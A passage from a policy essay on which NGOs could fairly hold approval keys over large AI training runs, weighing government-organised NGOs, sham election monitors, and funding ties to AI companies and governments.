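| **Strong ties now** | Prototypical GONGO, such as the Beijing NGO Association for International Exchanges | Government-influenced NGO, such as the Amity Foundation in China or CARE in the UK |
| **Weak ties now** | Spun-off GONGO, such as the March of Dimes in the US | Grassroots NGO, such as Oxfam |

The ties between a government and an organisation it founded can weaken or strengthen over time. The March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio run from President Franklin Roosevelt's White House. It later became independent and shifted its focus to birth defects. The Points of Light Foundation started under the first President Bush and separated from the government when he left office, though it stayed close to later Republican administrations. Some of China's environmental GONGOs have also gained independence.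 Other GONGOs stay close to the state and use the connection for their own purposes. The China Youth Development Foundation, for example, has used it to improve its standing with the people it serves.

Hasmath and colleagues find the debate over whether a GONGO is a "real" NGO unhelpful. They prefer a spectrum to a yes-or-no classification because it better explains how these organisations behave. They also point out that GONGOs can do good work, citing Azam, a Malaysian organisation with close government ties that made real progress on development and environmental protection.

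But a key body has to accept or reject each applicant, so it needs a cut-off somewhere on the spectrum. The typology does not supply one, because Hasmath and colleagues leave measuring strong and weak ties to later research.

Whether the Amity Foundation counts as a government organisation depends on where the cut-off is set. The typology classes it as an NGO that the state influences but did not found. CECC lists it among organisations that are in effect Party or government entities, because a provincial branch of the United Front Work Department, a Party body, oversees its operations. Both descriptions can be true, and Amity is also a working charity that had printed 150 million Bibles by 2016. A key body would mainly need to know whether the Party branch could tell Amity how to vote. Because Amity's charter provides for this kind of oversight, it should not get a key, however good its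 charitable work is.

The typology also gives a reason to repeat the checks. An NGO could qualify while its ties to government are weak, then accept a large government contract and a minister's nominee on its board without changing its founding documents.

### What ICIJ's three tests find

To quantify the problem, ICIJ's reporters and media partners spent months investigating the backgrounds of the 106 organisations recorded under "China" in the UN's list of accredited NGOs. They compared Chinese and English websites, looked up deleted pages in an internet archive, and checked leaders' biographies, annual reports and accounts.

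An organisation counted as a GONGO if it met any one of three criteria:

- more than half of its yearly funding came from the Chinese state;
- a current government or Party official held a leadership role, such as director or secretary;
- it made pro-China statements at the UN.

Fifty-nine of the 106 organisations met at least one criterion, and 28 of those met at least two. Officials helped to lead at least 46, and ten received most of their money from the state. ICIJ does not give a total for the third criterion, but the other figures limit what it could be.

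Between 31 and 41 organisations met the criterion on statements, if exactly 46 met the one on leadership. Thirty-one organisations met exactly one criterion and 28 met two or three, so if none met all three, the 59 organisations met 31 + 56 = 87 criteria in total. Subtracting 46 for leadership and ten for funding leaves 31 for statements. Each organisation that met all three criteria adds one to that figure, and at most ten could have done so, because only ten met the funding criterion.

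| Test used alone | GONGOs found, out of 59 | GONGOs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Most funding from the state | 10 | 49 |
| Current official in the leadership | 46 | 13 |
| Pro-China statements | 31 to 41 | 18 to 28 |

A key body that relied on a majority-funding test would have missed 49 of the 59. A government that chooses an organisation's director doesn't need to provide most of its funding, and may send the money it does provide through another organisation. The China Society for Human Rights Studies, for example, gets financial support from the China Foundation for Human Rights Development, whose constitution puts the foundation under the propaganda department.

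The leadership test does much better, but it is easy to get around now that it is widely known. ICIJ counted only current officials, so an official could resign and become an NGO's director the next day. Counting former officials as well would close this gap, but it would also catch the many independent NGOs that hire retired ministers and diplomats for their experience. A key body could bar people who had left government in the past few years. It should also find out who chose the director, because that matters more than the director's old job.

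These two tests would miss some government control even if used together. One of the favourable reports on China that CECC examined came from Halo Fund, a Hong Kong organisation. Hong Kong Free Press reported that a government department had edited Halo Fund's report. The department said it had reviewed the report but denied making any substantive contribution. An organisation with private donors and no officials on its board could still send its drafts to a ministry for review, and a keyholder could likewise consult a ministry before voting.

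ICIJ did not find that the other 47 organisations met its criteria, but that does not show they are independent. Viana David considers nearly all of the 106 to be apparent GONGOs, because he also counts former officials in leadership posts, legal ties to state or Party bodies, and Party branches written into an organisation's statutes. He cites a 2015 Reuters investigation that classed at least 34 of 47 Chinese NGOs (72 per cent) as GONGOs, compared with 56 per cent in ICIJ's study. This doesn't mean that Chinese NGOs became more independent over the decade, because Reuters included organisations headed by a retired official or overseen by a ministry, and ICIJ did not.

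ICIJ took its data on UN statements from ISHR, where Viana David works, so the two recent studies' agreement on what GONGOs say is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Why a key body should not judge opinions

The leadership and funding criteria together would identify between 46 and 56 of the 59 organisations, depending on how many met both. The other three to 13 are on the list only because of what they said at the UN. ICIJ had good reason to look at statements, since it wanted to measure how far Chinese organisations repeated their government's positions, but it would do harm to use the same criterion to decide who can hold a key.

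If a Chinese disability charity sincerely praises a new wheelchair access law in Geneva, it might fail the test for praising its government, even though nobody told it what to say. An American NGO that supports limits on chip exports could fail a Chinese version of the test in the same way. CECC's staff classed 80 of 162 reports on China as sympathetic, but they accept that a favourable report does not show that a government organised the NGO behind it.

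The test would also be easy to beat. A government could tell its GONGO to criticise a minor policy once a year, and the GONGO would then look more independent than an honest charity that happened to agree with the policy. New applicants would have no UN record to judge, so a government could also get around the test by founding another organisation.

Silence is even harder to interpret, because an independent organisation in China may keep quiet for fear that its staff will go to prison. In 2013 Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli as she tried to fly to Geneva for a training course, and she died the following March after reportedly being denied adequate medical care. Such fear doesn't make an organisation a GONGO, but it does raise doubts about whether it could refuse to sign if its government wanted it to.

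CECC suggests that the UN consider how freely NGOs can operate in an applicant's country. This is also a fair test for keyholders, and it concerns the pressure an organisation faces rather than its opinions. But a strict version would exclude every organisation based in China, and the Chinese government could then argue with good reason that the NGO seats belonged to its rivals. The body that admits keyholders could reduce this problem by accepting organisations whose leaders and staff live in several countries, so that no single police force could reach most of these people.

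An NGO's statements can still be a reason to look at it more closely. If it has repeated one government's position in a hundred speeches, an examiner should check its leaders and funding with extra care, but should base the decision on what that check finds.

### Election monitors that always approve

Election monitoring has had the same problem in many countries. Most governments now invite foreign observers, and an election without them looks suspicious, so a ruler who plans to cheat can invite observers who will praise the result. Researchers call these observers "shadow" or "zombie" monitors. Debre and Morgenbesser, who studied elections in Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt, call the strategy mock compliance, because the ruler appears to accept observation while avoiding the scrutiny it is meant to bring.

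Cambodia used shadow election observers again in 2018, after the authorities had banned the main opposition party and Western states had refused to send observers. *The Globalisation of Pro-Kremlin Networks of Politically Biased Election Observation* (Shekhovtsov, 2018) says the government therefore needed friendly Westerners to approve the vote. Morgenbesser's *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms* lists Rwanda, Belarus, Venezuela and Uganda among the other countries where shadow groups have worked.

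Many of these monitors come from organisations of states, such as the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), which links Russia with other former Soviet republics. Others are nominally NGOs. CIS-EMO, founded in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod in 2002, is legally independent, but its reports are almost identical to those of the CIS. In 2018 people with ties to the Russian government helped create another NGO, AFRIC, which later monitored elections in several African countries.

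Low-quality election monitors, those neither willing nor able to report fraud, attended about 23 per cent of national elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020, excluding elections in long-established rich democracies. A country's ties to Russia predict their presence better than its level of democracy does. A country that exports nothing to Russia has an estimated 42 per cent chance of hosting such a monitor at an election, compared with 60 per cent for a country that sends Russia a quarter of its exports. This is a correlation, but it fits Russia's record of sponsoring such groups.

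Friendly monitors seem to help the governments that invite them. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) studied elections in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies between 1990 and 2012. Its model predicted about 12 protests, clashes or similar events after an election that all the monitors criticised, and fewer than two after one on which they disagreed. Governments do not invite monitors at random, so other differences between the elections could explain part of this gap. But in a survey experiment in Turkey that randomly assigned what people read, those who read conflicting verdicts thought better of the election, and were less willing to support protests, than those who read only criticism.

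So a sham monitor can be useful just by making people unsure whether an election was fair. The same could happen with keys. If an honest NGO refused to sign because a model looked dangerous, and a GONGO published a confident report that it was safe, few outsiders could tell which one to believe. The refusal would still count towards a block, but the developer could more easily demand that the key body replace the NGO that refused.

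Election monitors can also be judged by their conduct. Serious monitors publish detailed reports, and many have signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observers, a voluntary code of standards. Of 141 organisations that monitored national elections between 2000 and 2020, 107 had not signed it. For 113 organisations, more than half of the final reports were missing or shorter than three pages.

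The two checks gave different results for 22 organisations. Fourteen of the 34 signatories failed the check on reports, while eight organisations that had not signed passed it. Signing a code of ethics is therefore weak evidence that an organisation follows good standards, and a key body should give it little weight. Past reports are better evidence because they take work to produce and other people can check them, although a rich government could pay for long reports too.

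Not everyone accepts the division into real and sham monitors. E-IR's *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* criticises researchers for assuming from the start that Western observers are impartial and CIS ones biased. It prefers the term "parallel" observers and examines how these groups present their work as adding to the range of views. In a practitioners' discussion on ACE Project's *"Zombie" election monitors*, one contributor wanted to keep the label for groups that exist only to discredit elections, while another pointed out that even well-known monitors often fail to publicise their reports widely. An honest group that monitors one election and has never heard of the Declaration can also fail both checks.

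### Whether anyone can tell an authentic NGO from a fake one

The UN Human Rights Office told ICIJ that it could not start separating "authentic" from "non-authentic" NGOs. It called the distinction unworkable and potentially open to abuse.

The first objection is partly about scale, since ICIJ and its partners needed months to examine 106 organisations and the UN has accredited thousands. The human rights office also has little power over accreditation, because the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations handles applications. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, who then led the office, said in 2015 that NGOs without true independence disturbed him, but that the Council could not keep them out once they had official status.

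A key body would have only a handful of seats and perhaps a few dozen applicants, so it could spend weeks on each applicant. ICIJ showed that outsiders can find out a great deal without the power to demand documents. A key body could demand them and reject any applicant that refused.

The different counts of Chinese GONGOs and the case of Amity show that more time would not produce a clean line between authentic and fake NGOs. But the facts behind those disputes are fairly clear. Anyone can read in Amity's charter that a Party body oversees it, without first settling whether Amity is authentic. It is fair to call a general test of authenticity "unworkable", but not specific questions about who can give an organisation orders.

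The second objection is harder to answer. Viana David wants the UN to distinguish GONGOs from independent groups, but he agrees that a blanket definition would be risky because authoritarian states could use it to narrow what counts as an NGO. He proposes judging each case by two criteria: whether a state has effective financial, administrative, legislative, legal or political control of the organisation, and whether the organisation consistently promotes that state's positions and avoids criticising it. The second criterion has the faults of any test of opinions. The first is much better, but "political" control is a loose term, and a hostile examiner could find it almost anywhere.

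States already use questions about independence to delay one another's organisations at the UN. The United States and Britain have held up Chinese applicants by asking about their links to state bodies. Those may well be good questions, but a government that wants to keep out a critic can ask the same ones.

The word "GONGO" is also used against critics of governments. UN Watch (2026), a human rights organisation in Geneva, describes an exchange at the Human Rights Council that September. UN Watch's director asked George Katrougalos, an independent expert who reports to the Council, about his report praising China and the $100,000 that China had given to support his work. By UN Watch's account, Katrougalos did not explain how he had used the money, but accused the organisation of running a smear campaign and misrepresenting his report, attacked its funding, and insinuated that it was a GONGO.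 UN Watch does not mention any evidence he gave for this.

Each side in that exchange suggested that money from a government or donor had compromised the other. In such a dispute, a key body should apply the same funding and control tests to both sides, and ask both for any agreement that lets a funder see or change their work. It should read the documents in the original language and let the applicant reply before deciding.

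The key body can also turn an applicant down without calling it a fake. An NGO that wrongly loses its place at the UN is seriously harmed because it loses a chance to be heard, whereas one that is refused a key can still publish, campaign and advise the keyholders. A GONGO that gets a key by mistake can help its government block any request. This justifies setting a stricter standard than the UN's and asking applicants to show who controls them. But the key body should refuse only for reasons it can document, because otherwise a government could keep any critic out by starting a rumour.

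## Does money from AI companies make an NGO unfit to hold a key?

A company that wants approval for its training runs could benefit from a friendly keyholder as much as a government could. It can give money to an existing NGO with a good reputation instead of founding one. Nobody can yet observe how a funded keyholder votes, but American companies have long given to nonprofits that comment on regulations, and economists have measured what those nonprofits do after a gift.

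### What nonprofits did after a company gave

In the United States, a federal agency must usually publish a draft of a new rule, accept comments from anyone, and consider them before it decides. Officials have reason to trust an argument more when a company and an unrelated nonprofit both make it. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues investigated how often companies and nonprofits that made the same argument were connected by money.

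The study matched two sets of public records: the comments that organisations submitted on federal rules between 2003 and 2016, and the tax returns of foundations linked to large American companies. Those returns must name the recipient of every grant above $5,000. The study covers 892 companies and about 11,000 of the foundations' grantees, all of which commented at least once.

Even if companies and the nonprofits they fund often comment on the same rules, that doesn't show that the money influenced the comments. The foundation of Bayer, a pharmaceutical company, may give to health charities, but Bayer and those charities would both comment on health rules anyway. The researchers therefore used firm–grantee fixed effects, which means that they compared each pair of company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years. This accounts for how often the pair usually comments on the same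 rules and tests whether they do so more around the time of a donation.

In an average year, 0.175 per cent of all possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. A donation from the company to the nonprofit in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 per cent of the average. The increase was 46 per cent in a stricter analysis that also allowed for companies and nonprofits being busier in some years than in others. In that analysis, donations made in the year after the comments showed no such link, so companies do not seem to have been paying nonprofits afterwards for their help.

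The 76 per cent rise is relative to the average for all possible pairs, which is tiny because most of them have nothing to do with each other. Pairs with a recent donation comment together in roughly 1.3 per cent of years, going by the study's own figures, so for them the extra 0.133 points is a rise of only about 11 per cent. Behaviour still changes after the money arrives, but a typical grantee's chance of commenting with its donor does not come close to doubling.

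The comments of a donor and its grantee also became slightly more alike after a recent donation. Their similarity was 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation above that pair's usual level, a change that was only weakly significant. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that grantees were using the same words as their donors to argue the opposite. They also did not find that the tone of the comments became more similar.

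Agencies seem to have noticed the grantees' comments. When officials finalise a rule, they publish a discussion of the comments they received. If a recent grantee of a company had also commented, that discussion was closer to the company's own comment by 16 per cent of a standard deviation. At agencies that regularly name commenters, officials cited companies with a commenting grantee 33 per cent more often than other companies that had commented on the same rule. These results concern the discussion and not the legal text, so the companies got more attention but may not have got the rules they wanted.

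### Bought opinions or funded allies

One explanation is that companies buy comments. Bertrand and colleagues retell a *New York Times* account in which the utility Florida Power and Light had given $225,000 to the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In 2014 the branch filed comments that repeated the utility's lobbying material word for word. Its director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the utilities "if we wanted the money". The NAACP's St. Louis branch criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When its president asked Peabody Coal about a missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends".

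The more innocent explanation is that companies look for nonprofits that already agree with them and help them speak. A third possibility is that the nonprofit persuaded the company. The Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for access to credit in communities of colour, received $150,000 from Bank of America in 2010, and the next year both objected to the same mortgage rule. Greenlining's chief executive told Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* that similarities between banks' comments and Greenlining's are evidence of successful advocacy, and that funding has never influenced the institute's positions. The statistics cannot show which explanation is right in any single case.

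Both main explanations are a problem for a keyholder. If money changes what an NGO says, it could also change how the NGO votes, which would in effect give the donor the key. If companies only fund groups that already agree with them, each NGO votes honestly, but only the groups that agree get company money to pay for researchers, lawyers and a long list of publications. After ten years, the key body might have a shortlist of sincere, expert applicants who all think that large training runs are safe, because the groups that disagreed never grew. Checking the grant agreements would not reveal this problem, because they would contain no improper conditions.

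The body that issues keys has to address an NGO's financial ties to AI companies before giving it a key. Disclosure, the usual remedy, lets a regulator who knows about a donation give the nonprofit's comment less weight, as Chicago Booth explains. But the signature of an NGO that depends on AI company money would count as much as any other, even if the NGO disclosed the funding.

Companies can also pay for silence. Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities, and dropped the effort in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. Because a keyholder's silence works as a refusal, a company can delay a rival just by getting the NGO to stay quiet, which is much easier to ask of a grantee than a signature.

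The American evidence applies only partly to keyholders. A nonprofit risks little by commenting on a rule, whereas a keyholder that approves a dangerous run risks its reputation and perhaps much more. Bertrand and colleagues also found hints that research and policy groups are harder to sway than other nonprofits, although the result was marginally significant at best. However, the link between donations and comments was stronger in industries dominated by a few firms and on rules that attracted many comments. Frontier AI has few firms, and its largest training runs would be contentious.

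### A charity that owns a quarter of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation meets the usual definition of an NGO and is legally a public charity. It is also the parent of the company OpenAI. In January 2026 it owned about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, and all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

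Nobody has proposed giving the OpenAI Foundation a key, but its case is a useful test of the rules. If the foundation had to approve OpenAI's training runs and a refusal reduced the company's value by 10 per cent, the foundation would lose about $13 billion. Most of the directors voting on the request would also be the people who had made it.

A funding test that looked only for large donations from AI companies would miss the OpenAI Foundation, because its wealth comes from what it owns. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

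A control test could also miss the foundation's tie to the company if the examiner applied the test too literally. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the foundation can appoint the company's board, so on paper the charity controls the company, not the other way round. The key body would also have to ask what other posts an applicant's directors hold, and what the applicant and its directors own.

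The overlap between the two boards has shrunk a little. An agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director who did not sit on the company's board, and in September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. That made two such directors out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' campaign site. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He may well vote against the company's wishes, but the nine directors who sit on both boards could outvote him.

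OpenAI presents the close connection between the company and its foundation as an advantage. Its chair, Bret Taylor, has said that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can give away. That is a reasonable argument for a grant-maker, but the same stake would give a keyholder a conflict of interest, because the foundation would have less to give away each time it made the company slow down.

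Some observers compare OpenAI's foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls pharmaceutical companies. Critics of OpenAI's structure reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board. Separate directors would remove the divided loyalties, but the foundation would still have a financial stake in the company it owns, so it should not hold a key over that company.

### How much AI money is on its way to NGOs

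The OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants was small relative to its wealth. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Their work includes technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans, and AI literacy.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged to give $1 billion over the next year, nearly 25 times as much. Much of this is for medical research and for easing AI's effects on jobs and mental health. But one of the three programmes on its website, AI resilience, supports technical work on reducing AI's risks, which an expert keyholder might do. Beaty reports that the foundation chose Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who was still working for the company, to lead its work on resilience.

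Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in October 2026 that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and that its board could add more as the company grew. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, and it might make large donations to nonprofits. It will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Because Anthropic will own the fund, a key body should treat a grant from it as a grant from Anthropic.

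Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. That pledge was worth $112 billion at the price in November's flotation, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic says roughly 20 per cent of its shares, including those pledged by founders and employees, will go to the "public good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

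Little of this money has arrived. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the pledges will be worth less if the share price falls. But NGOs may change their behavior before they receive anything, because an AI safety group that hopes for a founder's gift in two years already has a reason not to annoy that founder.

Some AI safety groups have been connected to this wealth for years through Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Its founders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, which AsiaOne describes as undisclosed, so that they would not profit personally.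 A safety group that depends on Coefficient Giving's grants may therefore have a main funder whose founders held a large stake in an AI company, even if the group has never taken money from one itself.

Outsiders will find it harder to tell which groups depend on gifts from employees. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that a donor pays into and later recommends grants from. When an employee gives through one, the NGO's accounts may show only the provider's name. Bertrand and colleagues could trace gifts from corporate foundations but had to leave out direct gifts by companies and large gifts by executives. Much of the new AI money will come from founders and staff, so the best evidence on corporate giving covers a different channel from the one AI safety groups are likely to rely on.

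### Which kinds of support should count

The AI industry supports NGOs in several ways, and a rule that treated them all alike would be too strict or too weak. A good first question is who could withdraw the support after a vote they disliked.

| Kind of support | Who could stop it |
|---|---|
| Grant from an AI company | The company |
| Gift of an employee's shares | The employee, and the company if it adds a matching gift |
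| Grant from a foundation with AI wealth | Whoever runs the foundation |
| Free computing power or access to models | The company |

**Company grants** should count in full, even when the terms are good. In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million for a research network on AI and children. *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings. Such terms protect the research that the grant pays for, but the company can still refuse to fund more, so a team that hopes for a second grant has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

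**Gifts of employees' shares** deserve more lenient treatment. The staff of one company can disagree strongly about AI, and an NGO with 300 small donors at Anthropic does not have to please any one of them. But Anthropic also offered early employees a three-to-one match, so if one of them gave an NGO shares worth $1 million, the company would add $3 million. Although the employee's choice triggers the match, the key body should count it as company money, particularly since the company can change the terms for future gifts.

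An NGO that keeps the shares also has a financial stake in its decisions. If it holds $20 million in Anthropic shares and its refusal to approve an Anthropic run lowers the share price by 10 per cent, it loses $2 million. It could also gain by blocking one of Anthropic's competitors. Both incentives exist even if the company never contacts the NGO. The key body can easily fix this by requiring keyholders to sell any shares in AI companies that they hold or later receive. It can't require the same of their donors, whose ability to give will still rise and fall with the share price.

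**Grants from foundations** need to be judged by what the foundation owns and who runs it. A family foundation that sold its AI shares years ago, and whose directors have no role in the industry, is much like any other private donor. A foundation that still holds shares in an AI company gains when the company does. If the company's directors or staff run the foundation, as with the OpenAI Foundation, its grants should count as the company's own. The key body would need to ask each large funder about its holdings and leadership, and an applicant whose funder will not answer should give up that funding or withdraw.

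**Free computing power and model access** are the hardest kinds of support to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Corps programme offers at least 400 organisations a $10,000 grant, free Claude credits, and help from fellows paid by Anthropic. This is a modest benefit for most charities, but access may be worth more than all other grants to a group that tests AI models for dangers, because only the developer can provide access to an unreleased Claude or GPT model. The developer could also easily withdraw that access.

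A ban on free access would exclude many of the people best able to judge a training run. It would also perversely make safety researchers pay the companies whose models they test. The key body could instead guarantee every keyholder the same tools for as long as it holds a key, as a condition of the system, so that no company can withdraw them. Until then, it should value free access at what the NGO would have to pay to replace it, and treat access that no one else can provide as a serious dependence, whatever its price.

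An NGO can also have ties to an AI company that involve no payment to the NGO. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research organisation, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as an independent body that helps the company pursue its public benefit mission. Cuéllar had announced plans to leave Carnegie, and the appointment was not improper. But a check of Carnegie's funding would not have revealed that its president had a role in overseeing an AI company, so applicants should have to list their leaders' outside posts as well as their donors.

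An NGO with ties to one company could stand aside whenever that company asks for approval, but this would work less well than it does for judges, because nobody would take the NGO's place. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the company would then need five signatures from the other six keyholders. The NGO would also have to stand aside from requests by the company's rivals and from any change to the standing rules that all the companies' chips follow, which would leave it little to vote on.

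An NGO should be ineligible for a key while an AI company, or people who run one, could seriously damage it by withdrawing support. Money from AI companies does not make an NGO dishonest, or unfit to publish research and advise keyholders. A grant that ended five years ago or a few small gifts from staff need not disqualify it. A percentage limit on funding from any one source could help define serious damage, though it would not cover company shares, access to models or outside posts.

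### Grantees that went on criticising

Some grantees do challenge their funders. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had campaigned over the company's restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation nevertheless awarded it a $450,000 grant. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant was for general support and put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for American charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition.

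This is a counterexample to the idea that every gift buys loyalty, and it shows that the foundation was willing to fund a critic. But it is weaker evidence of how PICO would behave as a keyholder. McKellar spoke soon after the award, before any question of renewing it arose, and he said PICO would keep asking for more grants from the foundation. A funder can welcome that pressure much more easily than a refusal that stops its next model.

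An NGO's members can also react when its leaders get too close to a donor. In 2011, the president of GLAAD, a gay rights organisation, and six of its board members resigned after the press revealed that GLAAD had endorsed a merger involving the telecommunications company AT&T while receiving money from AT&T. This kind of accountability depends on people finding out, and in this case it came after GLAAD had sent its endorsement. A keyholder's signature may start a training run the same day, so members could react too late to prevent it.

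### Backing that supporters did not know about

A case from California shows how a company can use the reputation of groups it does not fund. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, replaced their competing ballot measures on chatbots and children with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) publicly announced the partnership and described itself as the measure's author. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, the two had often been opponents, and OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored the year before.

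The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety groups for their support. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports that the coalition did not disclose, either to the groups it approached or in its public materials, that OpenAI was its main funder, and that several groups lent their names without knowing. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to advance the act. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group and says lawyers working for OpenAI founded it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes the leader of one nonprofit involved as saying the discovery left "a very grimy feeling".

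Readers of the January announcement knew that OpenAI supported the measure, but not necessarily that it paid for the coalition. A parent or legislator who saw a list of child-safety groups would reasonably think that the groups had assessed the proposal and its sponsors independently. In March another coalition, which included the digital rights organisation EPIC (2026), urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

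An applicant for a key could collect endorsements in the same way. Each endorsement would be genuine, and a check on the endorsers' finances would find no company money. The key body should ask endorsers what they knew about the applicant's funding when they agreed to support it, and tell them what it has found about that funding. It should also check who founded the applicant and who the founders worked for at the time. In the Californian case, checking this would have exposed the connection faster than searching the listed groups' accounts.

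Press coverage can't safely replace these checks, because anyone could now produce a hundred articles praising one applicant or smearing another at almost no cost. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described a news site called *The Wire by Acutus*, which ran AI-generated articles attacking critics of the AI industry. A supposed reporter from the site had emailed Encode, an advocacy group, with questions for a story about an AI bill. Model Republic found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for a political fund it connects to OpenAI, and concluded from circumstantial evidence that the fund appeared to be paying for the site.

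### When a company investigates its critics

AI companies also have an interest in who funds NGOs. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation and other members of Eyes on OpenAI. It asked for their internal communications about organising and funding. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company over the restructuring, and was looking for ties between him and the nonprofits.

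The nonprofits called the demands unusual and unsettling. Advocates saw them as intimidation and an attempt to discredit the critics by hinting that Musk was behind them. Robert Ross, who had served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, called the demands "distressing". OpenAI did not reply to questions from The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Chronicle's report mentions no evidence that Musk had funded the critics it names.

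OpenAI's question was still fair in principle. Musk also runs a competing AI developer, and a group with secret funding from one developer would be a bad judge of another's training runs. A key body should treat a rival's money the same as money from the company seeking approval. But letting a company do the asking is a problem. OpenAI can afford a long legal dispute and most nonprofits cannot, so a company can punish a critic even with a justified demand, by using up the critic's time and money.

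If the key body itself gathered this funding information before admitting anyone, a company would have less excuse to demand it later. The body could publish large donations and keep small donors' names confidential, so that an engineer who gives $500 to an NGO critical of her employer does not have to explain it at work. The rules should also protect keyholders' deliberations from legal demands by the companies they vote on, and provide money for their lawyers when a company sues. Otherwise even an NGO with no company money could hesitate to vote against a company, because it could not afford the legal costs that might follow.

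## When does government funding make an NGO dependent, and where should a limit be set?

Governments have funded NGOs for decades, much longer than AI companies have. In developed countries, they supply an average of 48 per cent of NGOs' revenue, according to figures cited in Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire's *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?* (2017). Many of these NGOs choose their own leaders and would pass a control test. A key body would still need to know whether such an NGO could refuse to sign when the government that funds it wants a training run to start.

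### How a grant can bind an NGO that no state controls

Suppose a ministry gives an NGO $2 million a year, half its budget, and the grant comes up for renewal every December. In November the government asks the keyholders to approve a military training run. If the NGO refuses, the ministry can let the grant lapse without giving a reason, and half the staff may lose their jobs. The director knows this even if nobody at the ministry mentions it.

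Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, write that officials may rarely punish nonprofits for political activity, but nonprofit leaders still worry about it. Some leaders report punishment, such as a lost grant or exclusion from important meetings. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire add that even NGOs with no government money may keep quiet in the hope of getting some later. A longer grant eases this pressure only until renewal approaches, so a key body should look closely at any large grant that ends during a keyholder's term.

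Earmarking, which means giving money for one purpose only, creates a different problem, since an NGO cannot use a grant for rural clinics to hire someone who can read AI safety tests. The grant also takes up staff time. A study of nonprofits in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, cited by Chaves and colleagues, found that those with more government money shifted effort from services and advocacy to grant-writing, fundraising and paperwork. The ministry funding the clinics could also close them after a vote it disliked, even though the grant has nothing to do with AI.

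In 2014 Australia put clauses in its grants banning NGOs from spending the money on advocacy. Governments also make demands outside the contract. In 2003 Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), told NGOs in Iraq that they were "arms of the U.S. government" and threatened to replace those that did not support American foreign policy. A key body can find a clause by reading the contract, but it can't find a spoken threat or a director's private fear that way.

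### Do funded NGOs become quieter?

Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire tested whether NGOs lobby less when governments fund them. They used data on 1,105 NGOs from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations that want to influence EU institutions report their income and lobbying costs. Their model predicted that an NGO with no government money would spend 36.4 per cent of its budget on lobbying, and a similar NGO funded entirely by government would spend 26.7 per cent. When they counted only money from national governments, the predicted share fell from 35 to 23.3 per cent. Money from the EU made no significant difference.

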